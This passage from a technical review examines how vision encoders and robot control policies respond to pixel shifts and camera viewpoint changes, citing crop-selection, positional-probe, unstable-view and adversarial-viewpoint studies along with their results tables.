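| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

Adaptive sampling handles whole-pixel shifts perfectly but not half-pixel shifts, which create intermediate values that appear on none of the original grids. The alias-free version handled both almost equally well. It also kept more of its accuracy than the other networks under realistic shifts of up to six pixels, though it is not guaranteed to handle these. It took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the standard version. This comparison does not show that the design would work as well for a self-supervised encoder or at the size of DINOv3.

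### Choosing the crop before encoding

Shifman and Weiss propose a cheaper remedy that leaves the encoder unchanged. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection (RICS), works as follows:

1. The program considers every 140 × 140 crop of the 224 × 224 image.
2. It gives each crop a score that depends only on the crop's pixels. In one version, it multiplies the pixels by a fixed set of random numbers, adds up the results and takes the remainder after division by a constant.
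3. It selects the crop with the highest score, provided that the crop also beats its eight neighbours.
4. The encoder processes only that crop.

After a one-pixel shift, nearly all the same crops are still in the image, with the same pixels and scores but slightly different coordinates. The same crop is therefore usually selected, so the encoder receives exactly the same input. This works even if the score doesn't locate the object.

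For an image $n$ pixels wide, crops $k$ pixels wide and shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels, the probability that the same crop wins after every shift is at least

$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

if the winner is equally likely to be anywhere. The numerator counts the crop positions that remain available after every shift, and the denominator counts those available after at least one. With $n = 224$, $k = 140$ and $\Delta = 1$, the result is $(83/87)^2$, or 91.0%. The table compares this bound with measured neighbour robustness, in percent, using the random score for RICS.

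| Largest shift | DINOv2 | AFC | Bound for RICS | DINOv2 with RICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 62.4 | 89.8 | 91.0 | 94.7 |
| 3 pixels | 40.7 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 85.0 |
| 5 pixels | 32.7 | 67.4 | 62.3 | 76.2 |
| 9 pixels | 26.9 | 55.0 | 42.3 | 61.5 |

The measured values exceed the bound because two different crops sometimes have the same nearest neighbour. DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%, or to 82.4% with a score that favours blob-like regions. On Places365, neighbour robustness rose to almost 97%, while accuracy fell by 1 to 3.5 points.

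Smaller crops would raise the bound but remove more of the picture. At 140 pixels, the encoder receives only 39% of the image's area, and a chair in the corner may fall outside the chosen crop. The bound drops almost to zero for shifts of 42 pixels. RICS therefore suits slight camera shake but doesn't help an encoder recognise an object in a very different part of the frame. The method also works only for whole-pixel shifts.

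### Position in DINOv3's patches

The tests described so far use one representation for the whole image. Newer work looks at individual patches, where position can be much more prominent. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a patch's horizontal and vertical position from its representation. They fitted each probe on about 2.5% of an image's patches and tested it on the rest. They used 100 microscope pictures of materials that look much the same everywhere, 100 pictures of textures and 100 images of random noise, so the content gave few clues to location. The table gives $R^2$ for the microscope pictures and the noise, where a value near or below zero means that the probe could not predict position.

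| Encoder | Position code | Microscope pictures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (small) | relative | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 (small) | absolute | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DINO (small) | absolute | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Masked autoencoder | absolute | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Supervised transformer | absolute | 0.07 | −0.05 |
| CLIP | absolute | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| EVA02 | relative | 0.09 | −0.10 |

DINOv3's high score is surprising because its position code, RoPE, makes the comparison between two patches depend on their distance from each other, not their absolute locations. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to output coordinates from random input, and it succeeded with RoPE. One likely reason is that images have borders. A patch at the left edge has no patches further left, so distances alone can reveal where it is. DINOv3 applies RoPE in every layer, and its position information grows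 with depth. *AutoRASOR* (2026), which uses DINOv3 to guide an electron microscope, also reports stronger positional similarity in later layers, averaged over 45 pictures.

A high $R^2$ shows that position is easy to read from the representation, but not that it dominates the representation. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) measured how position affects matching. The task was to take a marked point on one object, such as an animal's ear, and find the corresponding point on another object of the same category in a second photograph. DINOv3 often matched the point to patches at the same coordinates in the second photograph, whatever those patches showed.

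To correct this, Cuttano and colleagues gave the encoder an image of random noise and found the main directions in which its patch representations varied. Because the image contains no objects, these directions mostly reflect position. The researchers then removed them from the representations of real photographs. At the most lenient of three distance limits, the share of correct matches rose from 59.8% to 66.4% for the base-size DINOv3, but only from 66.8% to 67.1% for DINOv2. Position information therefore accounted for almost all of the base model's gap with DINOv2 on this test. The larger DINOv3 gained only 2.2 points.

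The cause is unclear. Cuttano and colleagues suspect the extra loss term that stabilises DINOv3's patch similarities, but the masked autoencoder encodes position strongly without it. RoPE alone doesn't seem to be the cause either, since EVA02 uses it and hardly encodes position. Training an encoder to fill in hidden patches encourages it to encode location, which might explain the results for the masked autoencoder and DINOv2, but the original DINO isn't trained this way and still scores 0.66.

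Removing position isn't always desirable. Cuttano and colleagues note that position can help a program label the sky, and they keep the original representations for grouping patches within one photograph. But ordinary segmentation doesn't seem to need much position information. Pawlowsky and colleagues retrained DINOv2 with a position code based on distances that wrap around the image, which reduced $R^2$ on the microscope pictures to −0.06. The retrained encoder segmented everyday photographs about as well as the original, although it did worse on objects that filled many patches.

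### Small objects away from the centre

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (Chew, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 CLIP-family encoders on 418 photographs, each showing an object and a piece of furniture. In 105 of them the object is on the furniture, near the centre of the frame, and in the others it is beside or underneath. For each photograph, the encoder chose among four descriptions, naming the object, the furniture, both, or something else. Every encoder chose "both", the correct answer, less often when the object was off-centre, with a largest drop of 56 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 76.7% for the large version of the original CLIP and from 62.9% to 31.9% for a smaller version.

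These gaps overstate the effect of position, because a pot on a chair and a pot on the floor also differ in arrangement and sometimes in apparent size. Excluding photographs of objects under the furniture made little difference to the gaps, so occlusion by the furniture does not explain them. For a cleaner test, Chew and colleagues placed small pictures of single objects on textured backgrounds, either in the middle of a seven-by-seven grid or in its outer ring. With the smallest objects, four encoders averaged 25.5% accuracy in the middle and 22.1% in the ring.

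That gap of 3.4 points is about a fifth of the encoders' accuracy above chance, if they chose among the ten categories in each test set and guessing would therefore give 10%. Even so, the objects' small size reduced accuracy far more than their location did. Accuracy on the rendered objects also fell much more with changes in size than with changes in position.

Chew and colleagues attribute the bias to the class token, which gathers information mainly from the centre, while other patches still represent the objects near the edge. When they made the class token draw more on the patches, four encoders improved by an average of 8.9 points on the off-centre photographs. But the encoders also improved on the centred photographs, so the average gap shrank only from 36 to 32 points, and the gap on the grids hardly changed. The class token evidently loses useful information, but this correction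 recovers it from the whole frame rather than specifically from the edges.

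## What the gaps cost when an encoder is deployed

Suppose a furniture shop wants to count its chairs with a camera. It photographs its stock from the front, trains a linear classifier on a frozen encoder's representations of the photos, and mounts the camera on the ceiling. The classifier computes a score $s = w \cdot h + b$ from the representation $h$, where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned, and labels the object a chair if the score is positive. Viewing a chair from above instead of from the front changes its representation by $\Delta$, so the score becomes $s + w \cdot \Delta$.

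The classifier fails if the change $\Delta$ has a large enough component opposite to its weights $w$, so even a change that is small by similarity measures can flip the answer. Training only on photographs taken from the front does nothing to make the weights insensitive to such changes, and the classifier labels the ceiling view without any sign of error. The same encoder would cause no trouble if the camera were mounted where the training camera stood.

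### Views at which the representation jumps

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, measured how abruptly an encoder's output changes around each camera position. For an encoder $f$ and a view $v$, their instability score is

$$\mathrm{ins}_f(v) = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} d\big(f(v), f(u)\big)$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of recorded views close to $v$, $f(v)$ is the representation of the image taken from $v$, and $d$ is the cosine distance. A view counts as unstable if its score is in the top 3% for that encoder and dataset. Every encoder thus has about the same share of unstable views by definition, so this share can't show which encoder is the most stable.

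The tests covered nine encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP, DINO, DINOv2, a masked autoencoder and several supervised networks. The images came from the CO3D videos and from ABO, a set of renderings of 8,200 household products at five-degree steps.

The unstable views were either accidental or rare. In an accidental view, the camera lines up with the object in a way that hides its structure, as when a painting seen edge-on looks like a line. A rare view shows an object from an angle that training photographs seldom include, such as a mattress seen from the front, which can look like a closed laptop. To sort the views automatically, Michalkiewicz and colleagues divided the unstable representations into two clusters and assumed that the tighter one contained the accidental views.

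The table gives CLIP's accuracy in percent. In the rows without a probe, CLIP chose the category name that best matched the image.

| Test | Stable views | Rare views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO3D, no probe | 78.6 | 68.5 | 48.4 |
| CO3D, linear probe | 98.8 | 95.2 | 77.5 |
| ABO, no probe | 40.2 | 22.5 | 0.8 |
| ABO, linear probe | 89.6 | 74.0 | 63.2 |

The ABO scores without a probe are low partly because the dataset's categories overlap. But even CLIP's top-five accuracy fell from 68.7% on stable views to 3.0% on accidental ones. With linear probes, all nine encoders did worse on both kinds of unstable view than on stable ones.

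Different encoders had similar accidental views but mostly different rare ones. Dividing the number of views in both encoders' sets by the number in either gives an average overlap of 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for rare ones. If the two sets are equally large, they share about 68% of their accidental views and 21% of their rare ones. This makes sense, because geometry determines when a painting shrinks to a line, whereas the training photographs help determine which angles are unfamiliar. (The overlap for stable views was 0.99, but two encoders that marked 3% of views at random would already reach 0.94.)

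However, the sorting is rough. Michalkiewicz and colleagues had a person pick out 1,000 accidental and 1,000 other views in ABO. The encoders' accidental clusters matched these labels 78.3% of the time on average, while labeling every unstable view accidental matched them 89.8% of the time. The "rare" clusters therefore probably contain many accidental views, and some of the low overlap may come from the clustering rather than the encoders.

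### Failures that no encoder could avoid

If a painting and a mirror look identical edge-on, every encoder must give the two images the same representation. A classifier can then do no better than name the more common object. If 70% of such images showed paintings, no system that saw only one image at a time could classify more than 70% of them correctly.

Most of CLIP's failures on accidental views don't come from this limit. Without a probe, CLIP named under 1% of ABO's accidental views correctly, but a linear probe on the same encoder reached 63.2% on objects the probe hadn't been trained on. The probe may have learned that a thin vertical strip in a product catalogue is usually wall art, but no probe could identify the picture on the canvas from such a strip. On CO3D, the accidental views also include frames in which something briefly hides the object, so a frame from a second later may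 solve the problem.

Rare views usually contain enough information to recognise the object, since people in Ollikka and colleagues' experiment recognised objects in unusual poses almost perfectly when they had time. A view that is unstable for one encoder may also be stable for another, because the encoders' sets of rare views overlap little.

When a view hides the relevant surface, the system needs another view, because cropping the same image or otherwise processing it differently can't recover that surface. *Look Before You Act* (2026) has a robot move its wrist camera to a better position before it starts a task, and adapts the training demonstrations to begin from such positions.

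### How an average hides a failure

Suppose that 5% of the photographs in a test are accidental views and the rest are stable. With CLIP's scores on CO3D, the overall accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 78.6\% + 0.05 \times 48.4\% \approx 77.1\%$$

Overall accuracy is only 1.5 points below the accuracy on stable views alone. In a test with 1,000 photographs, the sampling error is about 1.3 points, so the drop could easily be mistaken for chance. Scoring the 50 accidental views separately would show a drop of about 30 points, with a sampling error of seven points.

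Average accuracy also doesn't show how errors concentrate at a fixed camera with a bad view. If one of a retailer's 20 cameras films a rack of paintings edge-on, the average over all cameras is still 77.1%, but the system is wrong about half the time at that rack, every day and for the same products.

Programs that use an encoder can pass on such errors. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's representations to describe images, described a dresser seen from an accidental angle as a book and a mattress seen from a rare angle as a computer. Stable Fast 3D, which uses DINOv2 to help build a 3D model from one photograph, produced collapsed or distorted shapes. Michalkiewicz and colleagues suggest that encoders should output a measure of stability with each representation, so that such programs can flag unreliable answers.

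### Robots whose camera has moved

Camera shifts can reduce performance far more in robot control. A policy is the program that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into a robot's movements. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) reports that the success rate of a policy trained from one viewpoint fell to 6.3% when the camera moved by only 15 degrees. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites drops from over 90% to below 30% on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies the camera and other conditions.

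*Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* compares encoders under the same policy. It places 25 simulated cameras around each of five tasks, up to 90 degrees to either side of the original camera, and trains on ten of the cameras. Its method, VILA, infers a short code for what changed between two frames. Training makes the codes from different cameras similar when the robot made similar movements, so that the code describes the movement rather than the whole scene. A network then learns to predict this code from a single frame and serves as the policy's encoder.

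The table compares VILA with an ordinary ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Each cell gives the percentage of successful trials with the ten training cameras, then with the other 15.

| Task | ResNet-18, frozen | ResNet-18, fine-tuned | VILA, frozen | VILA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 76.0 / 47.3 | 97.0 / 77.0 | 72.0 / 60.7 | 99.5 / 94.7 |
| Place a part precisely | 14.0 / 0.4 | 57.0 / 8.7 | 34.5 / 10.4 | 69.0 / 19.8 |
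| Stack three blocks | 0.5 / 0.0 | 64.0 / 23.7 | 15.5 / 6.7 | 69.0 / 53.7 |
| Load a coffee machine | 6.5 / 0.0 | 63.0 / 0.4 | 29.5 / 4.0 | 63.0 / 12.7 |
| Put a mug away | 5.0 / 0.0 | 55.5 / 9.7 | 33.5 / 15.0 | 56.8 / 27.9 |

On the coffee task, the policies with the two fine-tuned encoders both succeeded in 63.0% of trials with the training cameras. With new cameras, the ResNet policy almost never succeeded and the VILA policy succeeded in about one trial in eight, a difference that a test with only the training cameras would not have shown.

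VILA had the advantage of pretraining on the same tasks, with several cameras and recorded robot actions, but such data don't guarantee a better result. CLASS, an encoder that also learned from recorded actions but represents the whole scene, reached 65.0% on the block-lifting task with new cameras after fine-tuning, below the ResNet's 77.0%.

*VIEWPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained the policy's encoder to predict the poses of the gripper and the object relative to the camera, which is almost the opposite of removing viewpoint from the representation. The robot's demonstrations all came from one fixed outside camera and a wrist camera. A simulator supplied extra images from many angles, labelled with the poses but not actions. The table gives success rates with unseen cameras in five simulated tasks.

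| What the encoder also predicts | Average (%) | Worst view (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4 | 0 |
| Object's pose | 55.2 | 0 |
| Gripper's pose | 45.2 | 0 |
| Both poses | 78.4 | 20 |

Predicting the object's pose raised the average by almost 18 points, but the policy still failed in every trial from its worst view. Predicting both poses worked much better, which supports the argument that an encoder should keep viewpoint information when a task needs it.

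The results on a real robot were similar. With four unseen camera positions for each of four tasks, the robot succeeded in 5 of 160 trials after ordinary training and in 109 (68.1%) after pose training with both simulated and real images. With the best alternative, which added artificially generated views to the training data, it succeeded in 49. Even with this pose training, the success rate fell from 78.8% for the smaller camera shifts to 57.5% for the larger ones.

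### Whether the encoder or the policy fails

VILA's tests compared encoders using the same type of policy. After fine-tuning, VILA beat the ResNet by an average of 4 points across the five tasks with familiar cameras and 18 points with new ones. But VILA still lost about 30 points when the cameras changed, so a better encoder only partly solved the problem.

The frozen ResNet's failures had less to do with new cameras, because it averaged 20% even with the training cameras, against 67% after fine-tuning. A network trained to name objects probably keeps too little information about their exact positions. As on the rendered objects, fine-tuning widened the gap in percentage points.

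Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, froze the rest of the policy and adjusted only what it receives from its encoder. The policy, π0.5, uses a SigLIP encoder and succeeded in 48.5% of simulated trials with new cameras. They rescaled and shifted the encoder's output $F$ as

$$\hat{F} = (1+\gamma) \odot F + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ each contain 2,048 learned numbers that apply to every patch of every image, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists number by number. After they had trained these numbers on one demonstration per task from the new view, the success rate was 87.1%. Small adjustments inside the encoder raised it to 90.8%, about the same as adjusting the whole model (90.3%).

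Li and colleagues conclude that the encoder's representation of space is mainly at fault and that the policy remains capable. The claim about the policy is well supported, but the claim about the encoder needs qualifying. Rescaling can't add information, so the encoder must already have represented most of what the robot needed. The problem was that its output didn't match what the rest of the policy had been trained on, and retraining the policy might have fixed that too. Rescaling could also have made the policy rely more on the wrist camera.

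Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HOMEWARD*, corrected the image and left the encoder and policy unchanged. In a simulator, they used the exact depth and camera positions to redraw each image as the training camera would have seen it. On the longest tasks in LIBERO-Plus, this raised the OpenVLA-OFT policy's success rate from 35.3% to 76.1%. Before the correction, the policies' first planned movements were 1 to 4 degrees off in direction and 17% to 28% off in length. One would expect this if a policy estimated distances as though the camera had never moved.

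Outside a simulator, a program has to estimate the geometry. When Lyu and colleagues used VGGT for this, the redrawn image of the moving arm came out torn, and success on a shorter set of tasks fell from 79.7% to 72.8%. When they drew the arm from the robot's joint readings instead, success rose to 91.4%. Across all 1,599 camera changes in the benchmark, the complete method improved four policies by 15 to 23 points, though OpenVLA-OFT did six points worse with it on the mildest changes. Lyu and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on a physical robot.

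Some policies also make little use of the image. Tu and colleagues blanked out the joint readings in a policy that receives both those and images, and its success rate fell from 64.6% to 19.3%. The same design reached 67.8% when they trained it without joint readings from the start, so the policy had come to depend on information it didn't need. But π0.5's success rate barely fell in the same test, so this weakness doesn't explain its failures with new cameras.

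### Searching for the worst view

A test with randomly chosen cameras can miss a small range of angles at which a system nearly always fails. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, introduced a way to search for such angles. From photographs of an object, they train a neural radiance field, a network that can render the object from any camera position. The search then works roughly as follows:

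1. The program draws a sample of camera positions from a probability distribution.
2. It renders the object from each position and measures the classifier's loss.
3. It shifts the distribution towards the positions with the highest loss, and repeats.

A separate term rewards a wide distribution, so that the search finds whole regions of bad views rather than isolated points.

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compares ViewFool's directed search with a random one. For Swin-B, a supervised transformer, random search produced failures 19.9% of the time and ViewFool 73.9%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 64.1% and 91.5%. Swin-B looks fairly safe under random search, but it has regions of viewpoints, found by the directed search, where it usually fails.

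Ruan and colleagues then trained classifiers on the bad views. In simplified form, they looked for the weights $W$ that solve

$$\min_W \sum_i \max_{p_i} \Big[\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_i}\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_W(R_i(v)), y_i\big) + \lambda H(p_i)\Big]$$

Here $R_i(v)$ is object $i$ rendered from view $v$, $y_i$ is its label, $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss and $p_i$ is the distribution of views. $H$ measures the width of that distribution, and $\lambda$ sets how much the width counts. The search maximises the expression while training minimises it. This version of the search, GMVFool, combines several bell-shaped distributions because an object's bad views can lie in several separate regions.

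The experiment used 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 categories, with one object in ten held back for testing. The table gives accuracy in percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs from these categories and on bad views that GMVFool found.

| Extra training views | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, bad views | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, bad views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 9.0 | 92.9 | 29.1 |
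| Random | 85.8 | 33.5 | 92.8 | 67.3 |
| Found by GMVFool | 85.7 | 59.6 | 92.6 | 83.1 |

The differences in the bad-view columns do not show up in the ImageNet column. Random views alone produced about half of the improvement for ResNet-50 and 70% of it for the transformer, so much of the benefit comes simply from seeing more angles. The search also showed that different sofas tend to have the same bad views, so a failure found on one object can help predict failures on others in its category.

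The benefit was much smaller on other datasets. Training on bad views raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet and from 64.7% to 66.0% on CO3D. Some of the large gain on synthetic objects may therefore come from the model adapting to rendered images.

A worst-case test doesn't show how often a bad view will occur in practice. It may also pick accidental views, where failure is partly unavoidable, and its search can't prove that no worse view exists. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) addresses this last problem with ViewRS, which calculates a certified radius, a range of viewpoint changes within which the method guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same.

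### What the safeguards miss

One safeguard is to detect unreliable views as they arrive. A deployed system usually has only one image, so it can't compute the instability score, which requires neighbouring views. Michalkiewicz and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict from one representation whether the view is unstable. For new objects, its accuracy was 82% to 97% on ABO, depending on the encoder, and 72% to 77% on CO3D, where backgrounds and lighting vary.

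These figures overstate how well the classifiers would work in use. Always answering "stable" would be right for about 97% of all views, so the classifiers must have been tested on a more even mix of stable and unstable views. Suppose a detector is right 75% of the time on both kinds, and 300 of 10,000 views are unstable. It catches 225 of them but also raises 2,425 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 is correct. At 90% accuracy, about one alarm in five is correct.

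Even a perfect detector of unstable views would miss mistakes on stable ones. Going by its CO3D scores, CLIP without a probe would make about 2,080 mistakes on the 9,700 stable views in this example and at most 155 on the 300 unstable ones. With a linear probe, it would make about 110 on the stable views and up to 68 on the unstable ones. A detector is therefore most useful when the system already does well on stable views.

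Collecting task data from several angles addresses the cause more directly, but the benefit may not extend far beyond those angles. Lyu and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on more than 20,000 additional simulated demonstrations with varied cameras and other changes. Its success rate was 95.7% on camera changes like those in its training, but 68.2% when the camera moved further around the workspace in long tasks. The fine-tuned ResNet in *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* also did worse outside its trained range, lifting blocks in 77.0% of trials with new cameras inside that range and 28.1% outside it. VILA succeeded in 93.1% of the trials outside the range.

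Reporting results separately for each angle would reveal such limits. In Li and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT with multi-view training averaged 65.2% with new cameras, but it scored 88.1% for small shifts and 42.1% for large ones. However, splitting a test into many angles leaves few trials for each. A robot that fails a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of succeeding in all of ten trials. If it is equally unreliable at 20 camera positions and is tested ten times at each, it will, on average, succeed in every trial at about one of them.

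Tests also need objects that didn't appear in training, because a system can work with new cameras and still fail on a new cup. Tu and colleagues' best policy averaged 78.4% with unseen cameras but only 34.0% in a separate test with unfamiliar objects. On the cup-placing task, its success rate was 52% with new cameras and 5% with new objects. Separate tests of new cameras and new objects still don't cover the combination of the two, such as an unfamiliar chair seen from the ceiling.
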